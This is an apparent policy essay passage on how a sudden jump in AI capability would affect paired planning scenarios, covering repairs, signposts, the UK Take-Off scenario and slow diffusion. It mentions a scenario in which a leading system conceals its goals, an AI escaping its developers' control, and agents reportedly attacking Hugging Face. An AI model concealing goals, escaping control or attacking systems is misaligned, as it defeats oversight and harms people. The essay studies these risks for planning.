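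A pair can therefore still guide the choice of policy if the better policy is the same with or without a jump, or if a jump is too unlikely to change the choice. The writers don't need to describe the jump in detail to check this, but they must judge which policy would leave people worse off after one, and by roughly how much. These judgments will be rough, since nobody has observed such a jump, but they are easier to make for some policies than for others. Keeping a team that can investigate AI accidents is unlikely to backfire after a jump, while a law that takes three years to amend might.

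### Repairs and their objections

Writers can include a jump in one scenario and leave it out of the other. CFG came close to this in "Plateau," where a final training run either brings modest gains or succeeds. If a jump does occur, one of the scenarios already accounts for it. However, officials don't decide whether a jump happens, so they may learn about a danger without learning how to respond. To compare two policies as well, writers need four scenarios, which doubles the work. They also have to choose one kind of jump, and preparing for a sudden gain in hacking ability would be of little use if the jump came in persuasion.

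Another fix is to tie both scenarios to an event instead of a date, so that an early arrival doesn't make them obsolete. Both could start on the day AI systems begin doing half of AI research and run for two years. But it is already hard to decide when such an event has happened, and a jump makes it harder because AI might go well beyond the chosen point within weeks. The stage the scenarios describe would then be over before anyone had time to use them.

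Planners can also keep the original pair and add low-probability shocks. The Government Office for Science recommends an exercise in which officials ask how a shock would affect a policy and what preparations would help. It distinguishes between the failure of a policy that officials expected to work, a break in a trend, and an event that nobody expected. Its examples are safety checks that fail because nobody can test a general system in every use, a newcomer that the big technology companies can't catch up with, and worldwide agreement on safety standards. None of these is a jump in capability, but a department could easily add one.

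The exercise takes little time, but planners can invent far more shocks than they can prepare for, and they will probably choose ones that resemble past events. They may also dismiss the worst shocks. The European Environment Agency cites research suggesting that managers may reject a scenario whose threat has no workable response. A superintelligence that appears overnight could easily provoke that reaction. A smaller jump, such as one that puts AI two years ahead of the trend, would probably lead to more useful discussion.

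An office could limit the damage by writing a new pair every two years, with a 19% chance of a jump during each pair. The chance of at least one jump over fourteen years would still be 77%, but a jump would spoil only the current pair, and the office could start the next one from the new level of capability. However, many policies take longer than two years to work, so a series of two-year pairs would never show the effects of a law like the EU's AI Act. The office could keep a longer pair for slow policies and accept that it is less reliable.

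Finally, planners can rely on signposts to detect when capability is leaving the assumed range. In *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire propose using finished scenarios to help people recognize important "weak signals." For example, someone who had read a story about automated research might notice that an AI company had stopped hiring junior researchers.

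Signposts fail if progress is hidden or too quick. The government that needed a year to prepare for month-long tasks had to start when AI could do 21-hour tasks. If it sees only models six months behind the best ones, and the doubling time is still four months, it has to start when the models it sees can do tasks of about seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026. If capability went from seven hours to a month in a single step, no trigger based on task length would leave time to respond.

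Sarma and colleagues therefore want to monitor several indicators in real time, so as to detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. They compare this to quantitative finance. Among other things, they would track scores on private tests and ask AI researchers how much AI helps them. Companies' records of automated research could give early warning of a jump caused by that research, because automated research takes some time to build up, but not of an unrelated sudden discovery. For that, a government has to rely on preparations it has already made.

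### What the UK's single Take-Off scenario shows

The British scenarios for 2030 cover a very wide range of capability, but only Take-Off is at the top of that range, so an official can't compare two policies or two sets of conditions at that level. A department that has tested its plans in Take-Off has considered systems that outperform experts at nearly everything, so a jump to that level would not catch it completely unprepared. But if a plan fails in that scenario, the department can't tell whether the cause was rapid progress, the arms race, or the leading system's hidden goals.

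Take-Off mainly describes accelerating progress, but to most people it would look like a jump. The American government has exclusive early access to the best systems, Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public gets them several months after that. British officials who watched only public models would be following systems about six months behind the best.

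The Government Office for Science also considers later breakthroughs possible in two of the less extreme scenarios, but mentions them only in short outlooks to 2040. After Slow Burn, a new design could surprise institutions that have grown used to gradual progress. After Transformation Economy, complete automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts. An official who tests a policy only up to 2030 won't see how it would perform in either case. In this example, the argument against pairs is right that the end date excludes a jump the office considers plausible.

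The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so officials also need their own estimates before they can apply a threshold like the 20% in the loss table. An official who thinks a take-off is very unlikely may rank policies by how they perform in the other four scenarios. One who gives it a 30% chance needs to know which policies would make it worse, which is hard to learn from a single scenario in which nearly everything has gone wrong.

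A second take-off scenario would help. It could have the same capability and the same race between the United States and China, but give independent inspectors the power to keep a system out of critical infrastructure until they understood its goals. The writers would have to explain how inspection could work, since the system in Take-Off conceals its goals and its reasoning is too opaque to verify. If they couldn't, it would be useful for a government to know that before spending money on inspectors.

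### Whether slow diffusion softens a jump

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to doubt that a jump in AI capabilities would defeat paired scenarios. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that diffusion depends on how fast people, organizations and institutions can change, and that new methods do little to speed up that change. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In fields where mistakes can kill, such as medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

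On this view, a jump in AI capabilities in 2028 might have only modest effects on jobs and growth by 2030, so a pair of scenarios about employment could remain useful even though its description of the technology was wrong. Take-Off assumes nearly the opposite. Unemployment is above recession levels by 2030, only about a year after AI surpasses experts, and physical and regulatory constraints have mostly not been an issue.

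Rapid growth in users is compatible with slow diffusion, because the number of users doesn't show how much they rely on the system. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT went from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. A person who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user, and so does a company that lets it run a whole department. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that diffusion is slow is about the second kind of use, which requires new procedures, contracts and often new laws.

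Slow diffusion matters in the loss table if it postpones the harm that a jump does under strict rules. Suppose two-thirds of the extra loss of 60 would come after the end date because companies adopt the new systems slowly. The remaining extra loss is 20, and the ranking reverses only if a jump is more than about 43% likely. With a 10% yearly chance of a jump, the total chance by 2030 is below that level, so strict rules are still the better choice in a pair for 2030.

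Some of the worst harms, however, need very little diffusion. A system that escapes its developers' control can do damage from inside the laboratory before anyone outside has used it. OpenAI's own agents probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and no customer had to adopt anything first. A criminal group or foreign state can also use a new system against thousands of targets without waiting for the rest of the economy to change.

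Defenders can use the same systems to find weaknesses in their software, which might cancel some of the attackers' gains. But a hospital still has to install the fixes on old machines it can't easily switch off, and a power company may need to test them for months. Defense therefore depends on the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, while an attack may need only one capable user. For a pair about cyberattacks, slow diffusion could make a jump in capability more harmful, even if it protects a pair about employment.
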